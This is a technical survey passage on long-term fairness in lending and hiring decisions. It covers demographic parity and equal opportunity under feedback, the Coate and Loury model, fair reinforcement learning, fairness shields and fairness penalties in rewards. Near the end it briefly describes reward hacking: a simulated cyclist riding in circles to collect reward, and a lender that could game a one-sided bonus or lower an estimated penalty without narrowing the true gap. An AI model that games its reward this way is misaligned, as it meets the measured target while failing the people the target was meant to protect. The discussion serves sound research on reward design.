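Equal opportunity requires a common threshold here, because qualified people have the same scores in both groups. A's rate starts at 0.28 and B's at 0.47. Unless A is more than about 2.4 times as large as B, the lender accepts medium scorers in both groups. After one round, A's rate is 0.34 and its medium scorers are profitable, so the lender would keep accepting them even without the rule, and A's rate rises to 0.47. If A is above that size limit, the lender complies by refusing medium scorers in B, and B's rate falls to 0.28.

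### What the constraints do to the final gap

Zhang and colleagues leave out cases like this when they compare fairness rules, and assume a unique equilibrium. Under that assumption, a rule's effect on the final gap in qualification rates depends on why the groups differ.

Suppose scores have the same meaning in both groups but the transition probabilities differ, perhaps because people in one group can afford more preparation after a rejection. Without a constraint, the lender sets a higher threshold for the group with the lower qualification rate. Either constraint lowers that group's threshold relative to the other's. Zhang and colleagues prove that this cannot widen the final gap in qualification rates if acceptance helps people qualify later, and cannot narrow it if acceptance weakens their motive to stay qualified. The disadvantaged group's rate never overtakes the other's in either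 case.

Demographic parity has the larger effect in both directions. Equal opportunity only brings the two thresholds together, while demographic parity requires a lower threshold for the less qualified group. Zhang and colleagues calculated the final gaps for nine randomly chosen sets of transition probabilities of each kind:

| | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance helps | Gap narrows by 1–21% | Gap narrows by 2–41% |
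| Acceptance weakens the motive | Gap widens by 4–14% | Gap widens by 10–52% |

So even when acceptance helps, most of the gap remained in every case.

The results are better if the groups have the same transition probabilities and differ only in their scores. Zhang and colleagues consider a test on which qualified people do equally well in both groups, but unqualified people in A tend to score lower than unqualified people in B. If acceptance helps, A ends up less qualified because its unqualified members are seldom accepted. If the gain from accepting a qualified person is large enough relative to the loss from accepting an unqualified one, equal opportunity always narrows the gap, while demographic parity either narrows it or puts A ahead. In nine calculated cases, equal opportunity left between 30 and 90 per cent of the gap. Demographic parity left a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points,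 and in five cases it put A very slightly ahead.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that either constraint creates a gap between two groups that would have ended up equal without it, if the groups' scores have different distributions.

Thresholds alone cannot always make groups equal, even if the lender can set a different one for each group. With the helpful probabilities above, a group's final qualification rate is about 0.17 if the lender rejects everyone and 0.8 if it accepts everyone, so no threshold can take the group outside that range. Suppose accepted people in a second group had a probability of being qualified in the next round of only 0.1 if currently unqualified and 0.3 if currently qualified, and rejected people had lower probabilities still. That group's rate could never get above 0.125. To reach the first group's range, it would need help that raises the transition probabilities,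 such as training or support after a rejection. Zhang and colleagues prove that raising any of the four transition probabilities always raises the final qualification rate.

They concede that these probabilities can be extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can sometimes reverse a conclusion. They also have no general result for mixed cases, such as when acceptance helps unqualified people but makes qualified people complacent.

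### Equal hiring rates and the incentive to learn

Economists had already studied why easier acceptance might weaken the motive to become qualified. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) consider employers who choose workers from two groups for a demanding, better-paid job. Only trained workers can do the job well. Workers decide whether to train before they meet an employer. The cost of training varies from person to person, but its range is the same in both groups. Employers see a worker's group and test result, but not whether the worker has trained.

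A worker trains if the cost is less than the extra pay multiplied by how much training raises the chance of getting the job. The incentive is therefore weak if the standard is so high that hardly anyone gets the job, or so low that almost everyone does, because training then makes little difference to a worker's chances.

In one version of their example, trained workers pass the test 40 per cent of the time, untrained workers fail it 80 per cent of the time, and all other results are unclear. Training costs are spread evenly between zero and the full value of the extra pay. An employer gains 1 from a trained worker in the job and loses 3 from an untrained one, so it hires people with unclear results only if at least half of their group is trained.

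Suppose employers believe that this is true of group B but not of group A. In B, training raises the chance of getting the job from 20 to 100 per cent, so 80 per cent of people train. In A, it raises the chance from 0 to 40 per cent, so 40 per cent train. The employers' beliefs are then correct, although the groups do not differ in ability or costs. No single employer can change how many people train, because workers train without knowing which employer they will meet.

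The government now requires equal hiring rates (demographic parity). If A is a tenth of the workforce, the most profitable way to comply is to keep hiring 84 per cent of B and raise A's rate from 16 to 84 per cent. Employers therefore hire everyone in A who passes or gets an unclear result, and two thirds of those who fail. An untrained member of A now has a 73 per cent chance of getting the job, so only 27 per cent of the group trains. To keep the rates equal, employers have to hire even more people who fail. In the end, only 20 per cent of A trains, half as many as before the rule.

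Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. Hiring rates are equal in every round, yet employers believe, correctly, that A is less skilled. If the government lifted the rule, employers would return to the stricter standard for A. The rule also allows an equilibrium in which 80 per cent of both groups train, but in this example that equilibrium is unstable. If employers believe that slightly fewer people in A are trained, A's training rate falls to 20 per cent.

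Coate and Loury prove that parity instead leads employers to hold the same beliefs about both groups if raising the standard always reduces the share of a group that gets the job, even after more people train to meet it. As a rough guide, this is the case if the test reveals little about training, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even when the incentive is strongest. Once employers hold the same beliefs about both groups, the government can lift the rule without changing their behaviour.

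Coate and Loury generally prefer a bonus for disadvantaged workers who get the good job. In the example, a bonus worth slightly more than a quarter of the extra pay would lead more than half of A to train. Employers would start to hire members of A whose results are unclear, and 80 per cent of A would still train after the bonus ended. A subsidy for hiring members of A can fail in the same way as parity, because it encourages employers to lower the standard. But if employers hire nobody from A, no bonus can persuade its members to train, and Coate and Loury think only a hiring rule could then help.

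Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, tested the theory in a laboratory. They easily reproduced the equilibrium in which parity works, but they did not reproduce the patronising one because participants invested more than the theory predicts. They attribute this to a certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a sure outcome. This could matter in the example, where training turns a likely job into a certain one. The experiment casts some doubt on the theory's prediction of how people respond to a lower standard, though a laboratory task is very different from a decision about years of education.

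Hu and Chen (2017) reach a more favourable result in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*. In their model, workers start in a temporary labour market and later move to a permanent one. Firms must hire the same share of each group into the temporary market but may hire as they like in the permanent one. Hu and Chen prove that the groups converge to a single stable equilibrium with equal outcomes. The constraint becomes less demanding as the groups converge and finally has no effect, because firms would hire equally without it.

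The results conflict mainly because firms can observe different things in the two models. In Hu and Chen's model, firms see how much each worker has invested in education, and workers enter the temporary market only if they meet their group's standard. A lower standard lets in people who have invested less, but never people who have invested nothing. In Coate and Loury's model, investment is hidden, so employers who need to hire more of group A end up hiring untrained people.

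Hu and Chen also assume that education costs less for a group's next generation when the group has a better reputation, meaning that a larger share of its members do well at work. Parity gets more of the disadvantaged group into skilled work, which improves its reputation and so lowers that cost. Their proof shows that a gap in qualifications leads to a smaller gap in performance. It also requires that the gap in performance not lead to a larger gap in the next generation's qualifications. Hu and Chen present this requirement as a consequence of parity, but it seems to depend on how strongly reputation affects costs, which parity does not control.

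Hu and Chen also prove that if firms want more skilled workers than they can find, even at the highest wage, some members of the disadvantaged group end up better off than under group-blind hiring and nobody ends up worse off. This result compares only the final states, and Hu and Chen acknowledge that outcomes before then may not satisfy any definition of fairness.

### Which group moves towards the other

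An institution can achieve demographic parity by accepting fewer people from one group or more from the other. *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) shows that the long-run result depends on which it chooses. In the paper's model, the institution can see who is qualified, so without a constraint it accepts every qualified person and nobody else.

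Suppose 60 per cent of B and 30 per cent of A are qualified. To accept both groups at the same rate, the institution can refuse half of the qualified people in B, which Mouzannar and colleagues call under-acceptance, or accept 43 per cent of the unqualified people in A, which they call over-acceptance. If it gains 1 from each qualified person it accepts and loses 4 from each unqualified one, over-acceptance reduces its total gain less than under-acceptance does when B is more than four times as large as A.

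Mouzannar and colleagues assume that both groups respond to acceptance rates the same way, and that qualified people are at least as likely as unqualified people to be qualified in the next round. They prove that under-acceptance then makes the groups equal, unless they start at one of a few exact points. Under this policy, the institution accepts only qualified people, and the same share of each group, so g₀ and g₁ are the same for both groups. The gap between the groups is therefore multiplied by g₁ − g₀ each round.

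But under-acceptance doesn't affect A, because all its qualified members are accepted with or without the rule. A's qualification rate therefore ends up where it would have anyway, and B's falls to match it. The final population is no more qualified than it would be without the rule, and may be less qualified.

Over-acceptance affects only A. Mouzannar and colleagues cannot guarantee that A catches up, because that depends on how people respond when the institution accepts unqualified members of their group. In Coate and Loury's patronising equilibrium, this response keeps A behind. If the groups become equal, the population ends up at least as qualified as it would have been without the constraint. Over-acceptance can also earn the institution more in total if the groups would have slowly become equal without it and the rule speeds this up enough.

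All these guarantees of equality assume that groups respond in the same way. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption and find that a gap caused by differences in the groups' transition probabilities persists under demographic parity.

Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, make the same assumption and get a still stronger result for parity. In their example, 100 people in A and 200 in B compete for 50 places. The 50 people with the highest scores would succeed, and the institution identifies them perfectly. Everyone who would succeed gets a place, so the institution satisfies equal opportunity in every round. From one round to the next, a group's mean score halves and then rises by five times the group's acceptance rate.

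If A starts with a mean of 1.6 and B with 1.7, about 15.5 per cent of A and 17.3 per cent of B get places. The means become 1.57 and 1.71, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.14. It keeps growing until A's mean approaches zero and nobody in A gets a place, while B's mean settles at 2.5. Under demographic parity, one sixth of each group gets a place, the gap halves every round, and both means settle at 1.67. Choosing the best people in each group is then the same as choosing the best people overall, so parity no longer reduces accuracy.

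In this example, parity affects how the groups share the benefit but not the average score. The average across all 300 people is 1.67 in both outcomes, because the number of places is fixed and each place adds the same amount to the total whoever gets it.

Paaßen and colleagues claim only that perfectly accurate decisions can keep groups unequal in some settings, not that their model is realistic. Parity breaks the cycle in their model because a place always helps the group, even if the person who gets it is not among the 50 best. In the lending model of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, borrowers who default lose points, so extra loans to a group can lower its mean score.

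## Planning ahead under a constraint that holds in every round

The lender in Zhang and colleagues' model must meet a fairness constraint in every round and considers only that round's profit. Deng and colleagues keep the constraint and let the lender maximise its total reward over many rounds. This can change how the lender complies, because refusing a loan to save money in one round may lose the lender more in later rounds.

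In the earlier example with high, medium and low scorers, the qualification rate of group A was stuck at 28 per cent because the lender refused medium scorers. Suppose the lender can accept only the high scorers or accept the medium scorers as well, and gains or loses 1 on each person it accepts. Its profit per 100 members of A is then:

| Round | High scorers only | High and medium scorers |
|---|---|---|
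| 1 | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 18.6 |
| Eventually | 10.2 | 27.1 |

A myopic lender never gives up the 2.5 in the first round, but a far-sighted lender with a discount factor of 0.9 does, because accepting people makes them more likely to be qualified later. Under equal opportunity, the far-sighted lender accepts medium scorers in both groups whatever the groups' sizes, whereas the myopic lender refused them in both when group A was large. The far-sighted lender would do the same without the rule, so the rule doesn't reduce its reward here. If acceptance instead weakened people's motive to qualify, a far-sighted lender would have a reason to accept fewer people than a myopic one.

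### Learning a policy from data

The lender in this example knows every probability. Deng and colleagues study a lender that has to learn the probabilities over a series of episodes, each with the same number of rounds. An episode could be one season of mortgage applications. As in Zhang and colleagues' model, the lender's policy can depend only on an applicant's group and score.

Before each episode, the lender estimates the transition probabilities by counting. If 1,000 people in a group had a middling score and got a loan, and 410 of them then moved to a higher score, the estimate for moving up is 41 per cent. The lender also adds an exploration bonus to the estimated reward of each combination of state and decision. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of times the combination has occurred, which makes the lender more likely to try decisions on which it has little data.

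To make sure that low scorers get some loans, the lender must also accept applicants at every score with a probability of at least k^(−1/3) in episode k. This minimum is 1 in the first episode, so the lender accepts everyone, and it falls to 1/2 by the eighth episode and 1/10 by the thousandth.

The lender then looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated group gap stays below a small slack in each round. Without the slack, estimation error could rule out the best fair policy, because a policy that is perfectly fair under the true probabilities can look slightly unfair under the estimates. Deng and colleagues make the slack just wide enough that the best fair policy meets this limit with high probability, and the slack narrows as data accumulate.

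The unknowns in this optimisation problem are the shares of each group that have a given score and repayment status and receive a given decision in each round. The expected reward and the acceptance rates are sums of these shares, which makes them easy to handle. The lender cannot see who would repay, so at any given score, people who would repay and people who would default must have the same chance of acceptance. This condition sets two ratios equal, and clearing the fractions produces products of unknowns, which are harder to handle. Equal opportunity adds more such products. The result is a quadratically constrained programme, and no known method solves every such programme quickly. Deng and colleagues used a commercial solver with a time limit of 300 seconds.

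### What the theorems guarantee

Deng and colleagues prove two bounds that hold with high probability once the number of episodes k passes a threshold. One limits how far the lender's reward falls short of the best fair policy's reward, and the other limits the true group gap, averaged over the rounds of an episode. Both bounds shrink like k^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

The cube root comes from the minimum acceptance probability. Over k episodes, even the rarest combination of state and decision occurs about k × k^(−1/3) = k^(2/3) times. Estimation errors fall with the square root of the number of observations, so they shrink as k^(−1/3). Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes a thousand times as many episodes, or a hundred times as many applicants per episode.

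So the lender approaches fairness as data accumulate, rather than meeting the constraint exactly from the start. The constraint holds, with slack, in every round of the estimated model, but actual applicants face the true probabilities. The slack can be very wide. With five score levels, eight rounds and 95 per cent confidence, the formula allows any gap until every combination of score, repayment status and decision has occurred roughly 200,000 times in each group. Reducing the slack to 5 percentage points takes roughly 80 million occurrences of each combination in each group.

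The proofs also assume that a person can move from any state to any other in a single round with at least a fixed probability C. For example, an applicant with the lowest score must have some chance of reaching the highest by the next round, even after a refusal. This assumption guarantees data on every state, but real credit scores seldom move that fast. The bounds become very weak when C is small. The equal opportunity bound has C² in its denominator, so C = 0.01 multiplies it by 10,000.

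The method also assumes that the best fair policy gives everyone some chance of acceptance and some chance of refusal, whatever their score. This assumption fails if a lender's best policy is to refuse all the lowest scorers. The method uses the repayment status of everyone in the training data, including people who were refused, so it doesn't solve the problem of selective labels.

As in Wen and colleagues' model of loan offers, the lender can always satisfy the constraint by treating all applicants alike, for instance by accepting everyone. A school with a fixed number of places could hold a lottery instead.

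### The test against a fairness penalty

Deng and colleagues tested the method on a simulation built from FICO credit scores of Black and non-Hispanic white consumers. They grouped the scores into five levels and gave each episode eight rounds. The lender updated its policy at intervals that doubled in length, up to episode 262,144.

The reward depended on the borrower's group as well as the score. In one group, the lender gained 0.1 times the score level from a borrower who would repay and lost 0.9 times the level on one who would not. In the other group, the gain was 0.9 times the level and the loss 0.1 times. A myopic lender with no fairness rule would therefore lend only to people with a repayment probability above 90 per cent in the first group, but to anyone above 10 per cent in the second. Deng and colleagues describe such a lender as potentially irrational and unfair. The test is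 demanding because maximizing profit leads to very different acceptance rates in the two groups.

They compared the constraint with a fairness penalty equal to λ times the squared gap in each round, for several values of λ. For a given reward, the constrained policy had a smaller average gap than the penalised policies, under both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Its results also varied less between runs. A second simulation with invented data gave the same ranking.

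The comparison is harder to interpret for equal opportunity because Deng and colleagues multiplied the gap by both groups' qualification rates before squaring it, to make the problem solvable. If 50 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other are qualified, the penalty is only 16 per cent of its nominal size, and it is weakest when few people qualify. Some of the constraint's advantage may also come from how well the solver handles each problem in 300 seconds.

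We can learn little from the simulation about harm to borrowers, because a loan in it helps almost everyone. At the middle score, an approved borrower has a 41 per cent chance of moving up, whether or not they would repay, compared with 32 per cent for an applicant who would have repaid but is refused. In Liu and colleagues' model, by contrast, defaults lower borrowers' scores.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that planning ahead does not remove the harm that Liu and colleagues found. They attribute this harm to a mismatch between the lender's reward and the group's well-being. A far-sighted lender counts a fall in a group's scores only as lost future profit, and if the group is a small minority, that loss may be too small to stop the lender from making bad loans to it.

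### A rule against favouring the worse option

In Deng and colleagues' method, the lender may treat groups unequally while it learns. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) do not allow this in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a system allowed to be unfair while learning could badly mistreat the people it learns from, especially if it never really stops learning.

Jabbari and colleagues' constraint compares actions, such as hiring from one pool of applicants or another, by their long-term value Q*(s, a), which is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In every round, the decision-maker must not give an action a higher probability than another action whose long-term value is at least as high. They use long-term value because a rule based on immediate reward would forbid an employer from accepting short-term losses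 to build a better workforce later.

An employer who already knows the values can follow the rule without giving up any reward, since some optimal policy always satisfies it. The rule also permits what Jabbari and colleagues call conditional discrimination, where an employer always hires from pool A when A is better but tosses a coin when B is better. "Better" means better for the employer, so the rule does not account for what happens to the applicants.

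The difficulty arises during learning. Suppose an employer chooses repeatedly between a familiar pool and an unfamiliar one. Each hire from the unfamiliar pool moves the employer one step along a chain, and any hire from the familiar pool sends it back to the start. Every state before the last gives a reward of ½. The last state, 20 steps away, gives either ½ or 1. If it gives ½, the two pools are equally good everywhere and the employer has to choose between them with equal probability. If it gives 1, the unfamiliar pool is better. The employer can't tell which is true until it reaches the last state, so it has to choose with equal probability until then.

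Reaching the end takes 20 hires in a row from the unfamiliar pool. An employer who chooses between the pools by flipping a fair coin needs about 2.1 million hires on average to get there, whereas one free to explore needs 20. Jabbari and colleagues prove that with n states and k actions, the number of steps a fair learner needs to perform well can grow like kⁿ. Without the fairness rule, the number for standard methods grows only polynomially in n.

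One of two proposed relaxations of the rule lets the employer favour a worse action by at most α in probability. This barely helps. With α = 0.1, the employer can choose the unfamiliar pool 55 per cent of the time, but still needs about 350,000 hires to reach the end of the chain.

The other lets the employer favour an action freely unless its long-term value is more than α below that of an alternative. The employer then needs to learn consequences only up to the point where discounting shrinks anything later to less than α. The learning time is no longer exponential in the number of states, but it is still exponential in 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is higher for a more far-sighted employer. For two actions, the factor 2^(1/(1 − γ)) is about 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99.

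Jabbari and colleagues' Fair-E³ algorithm achieves this. In states where it has little data, it chooses actions uniformly at random, which is always fair. Once it has reliable estimates for a state, it discards every action whose estimated value is clearly below the best, and uses the rest either to explore or to earn reward. It can't use an exploration bonus like Deng and colleagues', because a bonus favours actions before anyone knows whether they are better. The running time is polynomial in everything except 1/(1 − γ), but it is far from practical. For ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the bound exceeds 10²¹ steps even without its constants.

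The relaxation also removes much of the protection. If two pools are equally good, or differ by less than α, the employer may hire from the same one every time. Demographic parity and Jabbari and colleagues' original rule would both forbid this.

### Overriding decisions to keep the gap within bounds

A policy with equal acceptance probabilities can still produce unequal acceptance rates by chance. If a lender considers 25 people from each of two groups and accepts each person with probability one half, the groups' acceptance rates will differ by more than 10 percentage points nearly half the time. An employer whose regulator checks the actual figures at the end of the year therefore cannot rely on a theorem about probabilities.

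*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes a shield, a separate program that can override a decision-making system. The shield receives each applicant's group, the system's recommendation and the cost of changing it, then issues the final decision. After a set number of decisions, the gap between the groups' actual acceptance rates must be within a tolerance in every possible run.

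To find the cheapest way of doing this, Cano and colleagues work backwards from the last decision. At the end, the remaining cost is zero if the gap is within the tolerance and infinite if it is not. Before that, for each possible next applicant, the shield compares two numbers:

- the expected future cost after following the recommendation
- the cost of an override plus the expected future cost after it

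It takes the smaller one. For demographic parity, the calculation needs only four running totals: the number of applicants and the number accepted in each group. The calculation took about a second for 100 decisions.

Suppose the tolerance is 10 percentage points and one of ten decisions remains. The lender has accepted 3 of 5 applicants from A and 2 of 4 from B. If the last applicant is from B, the shield has to accept, because a refusal would leave acceptance rates of 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. If the applicant is from A, it has to refuse, because an acceptance would leave rates of 67 and 50 per cent. The applicant's quality doesn't affect the decision in either case, so keeping the treatment of the groups equal may disadvantage the last applicant.

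The shield needs the number of decisions in advance, the override costs, and the probabilities of different applicants and recommendations. Errors in these probabilities raise the total override cost but do not break the fairness guarantee, which covers every possible sequence. The same should be true if earlier decisions change who applies, but the shield's plan doesn't account for this population feedback, which Cano and colleagues leave to future work. For equal opportunity, the shield also needs data after each decision on whether the person was qualified, so selective labels are a problem here too.

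Cano and colleagues tested shields on four standard datasets, with runs of 100 decisions for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity. The final gap never exceeded the tolerance with a shield, but without one it did so in 44 per cent of cases for demographic parity and 65 per cent for equal opportunity. At a tolerance of 10 points, the loss of accuracy was usually modest for demographic parity but sometimes very large for equal opportunity. On German credit data with gender as the group, the loss was 0.3 to 1.4 per cent for demographic parity and 52 to 54 per cent for equal opportunity.

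### When no decision satisfies the constraint

At the start of a run, a shield can always comply by accepting everyone or refusing everyone, and a tight tolerance may force it to do so. Suppose a run has ten decisions and a tolerance of 5 points, and the first nine applicants are from A and the tenth is from B. B's acceptance rate will be either 0 or 100 per cent, so the shield can comply only if it has accepted all nine people from A or refused all nine. The shield must allow for this order of arrival, however unlikely it is, so it can't accept some members of A and refuse others until someone from B has appeared.

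If a regulator checks the overall gap repeatedly, past decisions can make it impossible to guarantee compliance at the next check. In an example adapted from Cano and colleagues, the lender has accepted 1 of 2 applicants from A and 49 of 98 from B, so the gap is zero. The next check comes after another 100 decisions, again with a tolerance of 5 points. Suppose the next 99 applicants are all from B. If the 100th is also from B, A's rate stays at 50 per cent, so B's must be within 5 points of 50. If the 100th is from A, A's rate becomes 33 or 67 per cent, so B's must be within 5 points of that rate instead. Whatever the shield does with the first 99 applicants, the lender could fail the check because of which group the 100th comes from.

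Starting afresh in each period can still leave a large overall gap, even when both groups have equal rates within each period, as in Xu and colleagues' example of the bank with red and blue applicants. But Cano and colleagues prove that a shield that restarts each period keeps the overall gap within the tolerance if both groups send the same number of applicants in every period.

Another option is to keep each group's acceptance rate within a fixed band, say 40 to 50 per cent. If a group's rate is in the band in every period, its overall rate is too, so the overall gap can't exceed 10 points. But a group with one applicant can only have a rate of 0 or 100 per cent. For a band 10 points wide, the guarantee requires at least ten applicants from each group in every period, and the shield does not intervene when there are fewer. A third option is to replan at the start of each period, taking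 past decisions into account. This can fail as in the example above, so its guarantee also requires enough applicants from both groups.

Over ten periods of 50 decisions, the share of runs that met the constraint was:

| Type of shield | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts each period | 95.7% | 100% |
| Keeps each group's rate in a band | 83.1% | 56.4% |
| Makes a new plan from past decisions | 100% | 100% |

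The shield that restarts did well even though the groups never had equal numbers of applicants. The third shield had a perfect record on equal opportunity, but this was partly luck, because the condition its guarantee depends on held in only about half of the runs.

### Random overrides

These shields tend to stay idle until the gap is about to become too large and then take over completely. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) replaces this abrupt switch with random overrides that become more likely as the gap grows. In the simplest case, a website shows each visitor an advertisement from company A or company B. If the website picks A 65 per cent of the time and the target is 50 per cent, the shield must be set to override a choice of A with probability 0.15/0.65, or about 23 per cent, when A's share is at the target. A's share then converges to 50 per cent,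 and the shield overrides 15 per cent of all choices in the long run.

The trade-off is a weaker guarantee in the short term. The share stays within a tolerated range only with high probability, and only after an initial period. Some initial period is unavoidable. After four decisions, for example, an acceptance rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, so no shield could keep it between 60 and 70. The general bound in Cano and colleagues' later paper is loose. For a range of 10 points either side of the target, it guarantees a chance below 5 per cent of being outside the range at a given moment only after about 12,000 decisions. A more exact calculation for the early decisions gives better figures.

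On three of the standard datasets, with 500 people per run, the average final gap in acceptance rates was 2.6 percentage points for the new shields, 3.6 for the shield that restarts, and 7.2 for the shield that makes new plans. The shield that makes new plans needed only about 6 overrides per run, compared with about 24 for the others, because it lets the gap stay near the limit. For a lender, random overrides also carry the legal risk that Lee and colleagues see in granting loans at random.

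If the system's own probabilities change over time in an unknown way, as they may when applicants respond to decisions, no shield that leaves the system any real influence can guarantee convergence to a target. A random shield can still keep A's share within a range in the long run. Its width depends on how sharply the overrides increase. For two of Cano and colleagues' settings, their theorem gives a range of 25 to 75 per cent for the gentler shield and about 43 to 57 per cent for the steeper one.

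## What a fairness penalty in the reward can secure

A per-round constraint forbids some policies, and a shield overrides some decisions. A fairness penalty only subtracts from the reward when there is a gap, so the lender may still choose a policy with a large gap if the profit is high enough.

### How the penalty reaches today's decision

The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the lender can expect from that state onwards under the best policy. With a fairness penalty, the value satisfies the Bellman equation

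V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − λΔ(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] },

where s is the present state, a is the decision, Δ(s, a) is this round's gap and E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. That value already includes the penalty for the next round's gap and, through the states that follow, the penalties for all later rounds. The lender therefore charges each decision for the gaps it expects the decision to cause later. A gap n rounds ahead counts γⁿ times as much as a gap today. A 10-point gap in ten years counts as 3.5 points today at γ = 0.9 and as 9 points at γ = 0.99.

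Take the earlier example in which group A's qualification rate is stuck at 28 per cent because the lender refuses its medium scorers, while group B's rate stays at 47 per cent. If the lender starts to accept medium scorers in A, the gap in qualification rates falls from 19.3 points to 12.8 after one year, 8.4 after two and 5.6 after three. The discounted sum of the gaps over all years is:

| Discount factor γ | Lender keeps refusing A's medium scorers | Lender accepts them |
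|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| 0.2 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| 0.9 | 193.5 | 47.7 |

At γ = 0, the penalty has no effect however large λ is, because this year's decisions cannot change this year's qualification rates. At γ = 0.2, accepting medium scorers costs the lender about 1.3 in discounted profit per 100 members of A, so without a penalty it refuses them. But accepting them also reduces the discounted gap by 1.9 points, so the lender accepts them once λ exceeds about 0.7 per point. At γ = 0.9, the lender accepts them even without a penalty, because doing so increases its discounted profit.

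The Bellman equation requires the gap to depend only on the present state and decision, but the gap often depends on earlier rounds too. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) simulate a bank whose reward in each round is minus the difference between the numbers of loans that two groups have received so far. The right decision for the same applicants may depend on which group is ahead, so the state has to include the running totals. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough only if the fairness measure takes a finite number of values. A running total can grow without limit, but a bank can still store it for as long as it uses the policy.

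Penalising the running total in every round also affects timing. In an example from the same paper, two countries each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 doses to each country every month. A penalty on the final difference is zero for both plans. A penalty on each month's running difference favours the even plan, because under the first plan country A is ahead by 20,000 doses after month one, 40,000 after month two and 20,000 after month three.

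### Penalising acceptance rates or qualification rates

A fairness penalty gives the lender a direct reason to make the groups themselves more equal only if it applies to the gap in their scores or qualification rates, rather than to the gap in the lender's acceptance rates. In Coate and Loury's patronising equilibrium, for example, hiring rates are equal but one group trains far less, so a penalty on the hiring gap would be zero in every round, whatever its weight.

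But the lender can reduce a population gap from either end. In the example with medium scorers, it has these options:

| Medium scorers | Gap in acceptance rates, first year | Discounted sum of gaps in qualification rates, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in A, accepted in B | 30.8 points | 193.5 |
| Accepted in both groups | 11.6 points | 47.7 |
| Refused in both groups | 8.7 points | 40.9 |

Refusing medium scorers in both groups gives the lowest figure in both columns, because B's qualification rate would fall faster than A's would rise. Only the lost profit counts against this policy. The lender's yearly profit per 100 members of B would fall from 27.1 towards 10.2, a loss that matters less the smaller B is.

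Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, penalise the difference between two groups' qualification gains. They score each change in a person's qualifications and add the scores over all rounds. The expected total satisfies its own Bellman equation, so standard learning methods can estimate it. The penalty is a weight times the squared difference between the groups' average totals.

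The gains from each round add up to the overall change from start to finish, so this penalty doesn't count any initial gap. If A begins at 40 and B at 70 and both gain 10, the 30-point gap remains and the penalty is zero. Lear and Zhang therefore offer a second version, which treats the initial gap as a difference in gains from an earlier, imaginary round.

The difference in gains can be divided into three parts. One part would arise even if the lender refused everyone. A direct part comes from an approval's effect on the borrower's qualifications in the same round. A delayed part arises because decisions move people to scores from which they later gain more or less. In simulated lending, training reduced the direct part more than the delayed part, so a penalty that formally covers every round may still act mostly on immediate effects.

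A penalty on the population gap also does not keep decisions equal in the short term. In the loan simulation in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long-term fairness term alone did not ensure equal opportunity in each round.

Selective labels are also a problem for a penalty on qualification rates. Valdrighi and colleagues study a lender that fills in the missing outcomes with predictions, and show that the error in a group's estimated qualification rate is its refusal rate multiplied by the average prediction error among the people refused. If the lender refuses 80 per cent of A and overestimates the repayment rate of those refused by 10 percentage points, its estimate of A's qualification rate is 8 points too high. A system that maximises a reward based on this estimate could reduce the penalty by refusing more of A, without changing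 the true gap.

### Why a fairness penalty is not reward shaping

Researchers sometimes call a fairness term in the reward "reward shaping". In the strict sense, shaping means adding a reward that helps a system learn faster but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the additions that have this property. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add

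F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains. This requires γ below 1 and a bounded Φ. The lender cannot change where it starts, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

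Other additions can change the optimal policy in unexpected ways. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the cyclist rode in circles. Similarly, a lender that earned a bonus whenever a gap narrowed, but faced no penalty when it widened, could keep collecting the bonus by repeatedly widening and narrowing the gap.

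Rewarding the lender for progress towards equality can help a system learn faster, but it does nothing for fairness in the end if the reward discounts next year's gap by γ. With Φ set to −λ times the gap in qualification rates, the lender receives λ(gap now − γ × gap next year) each year. In the example with medium scorers, these rewards add up to 19.3λ whether the lender accepts A's medium scorers or refuses them forever. Without the γ, the yearly reward is λ(gap now − gap next year), which leaves a weak fairness penalty, equivalent at γ = 0.9 to penalising later gaps at about a ninth of λ.

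If decisions stop after a fixed number of rounds, the fairness rewards leave a penalty on the final gap. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) give the adjustment to the last round that cancels this penalty. Someone who wants the lender to reduce the final gap should keep the penalty.

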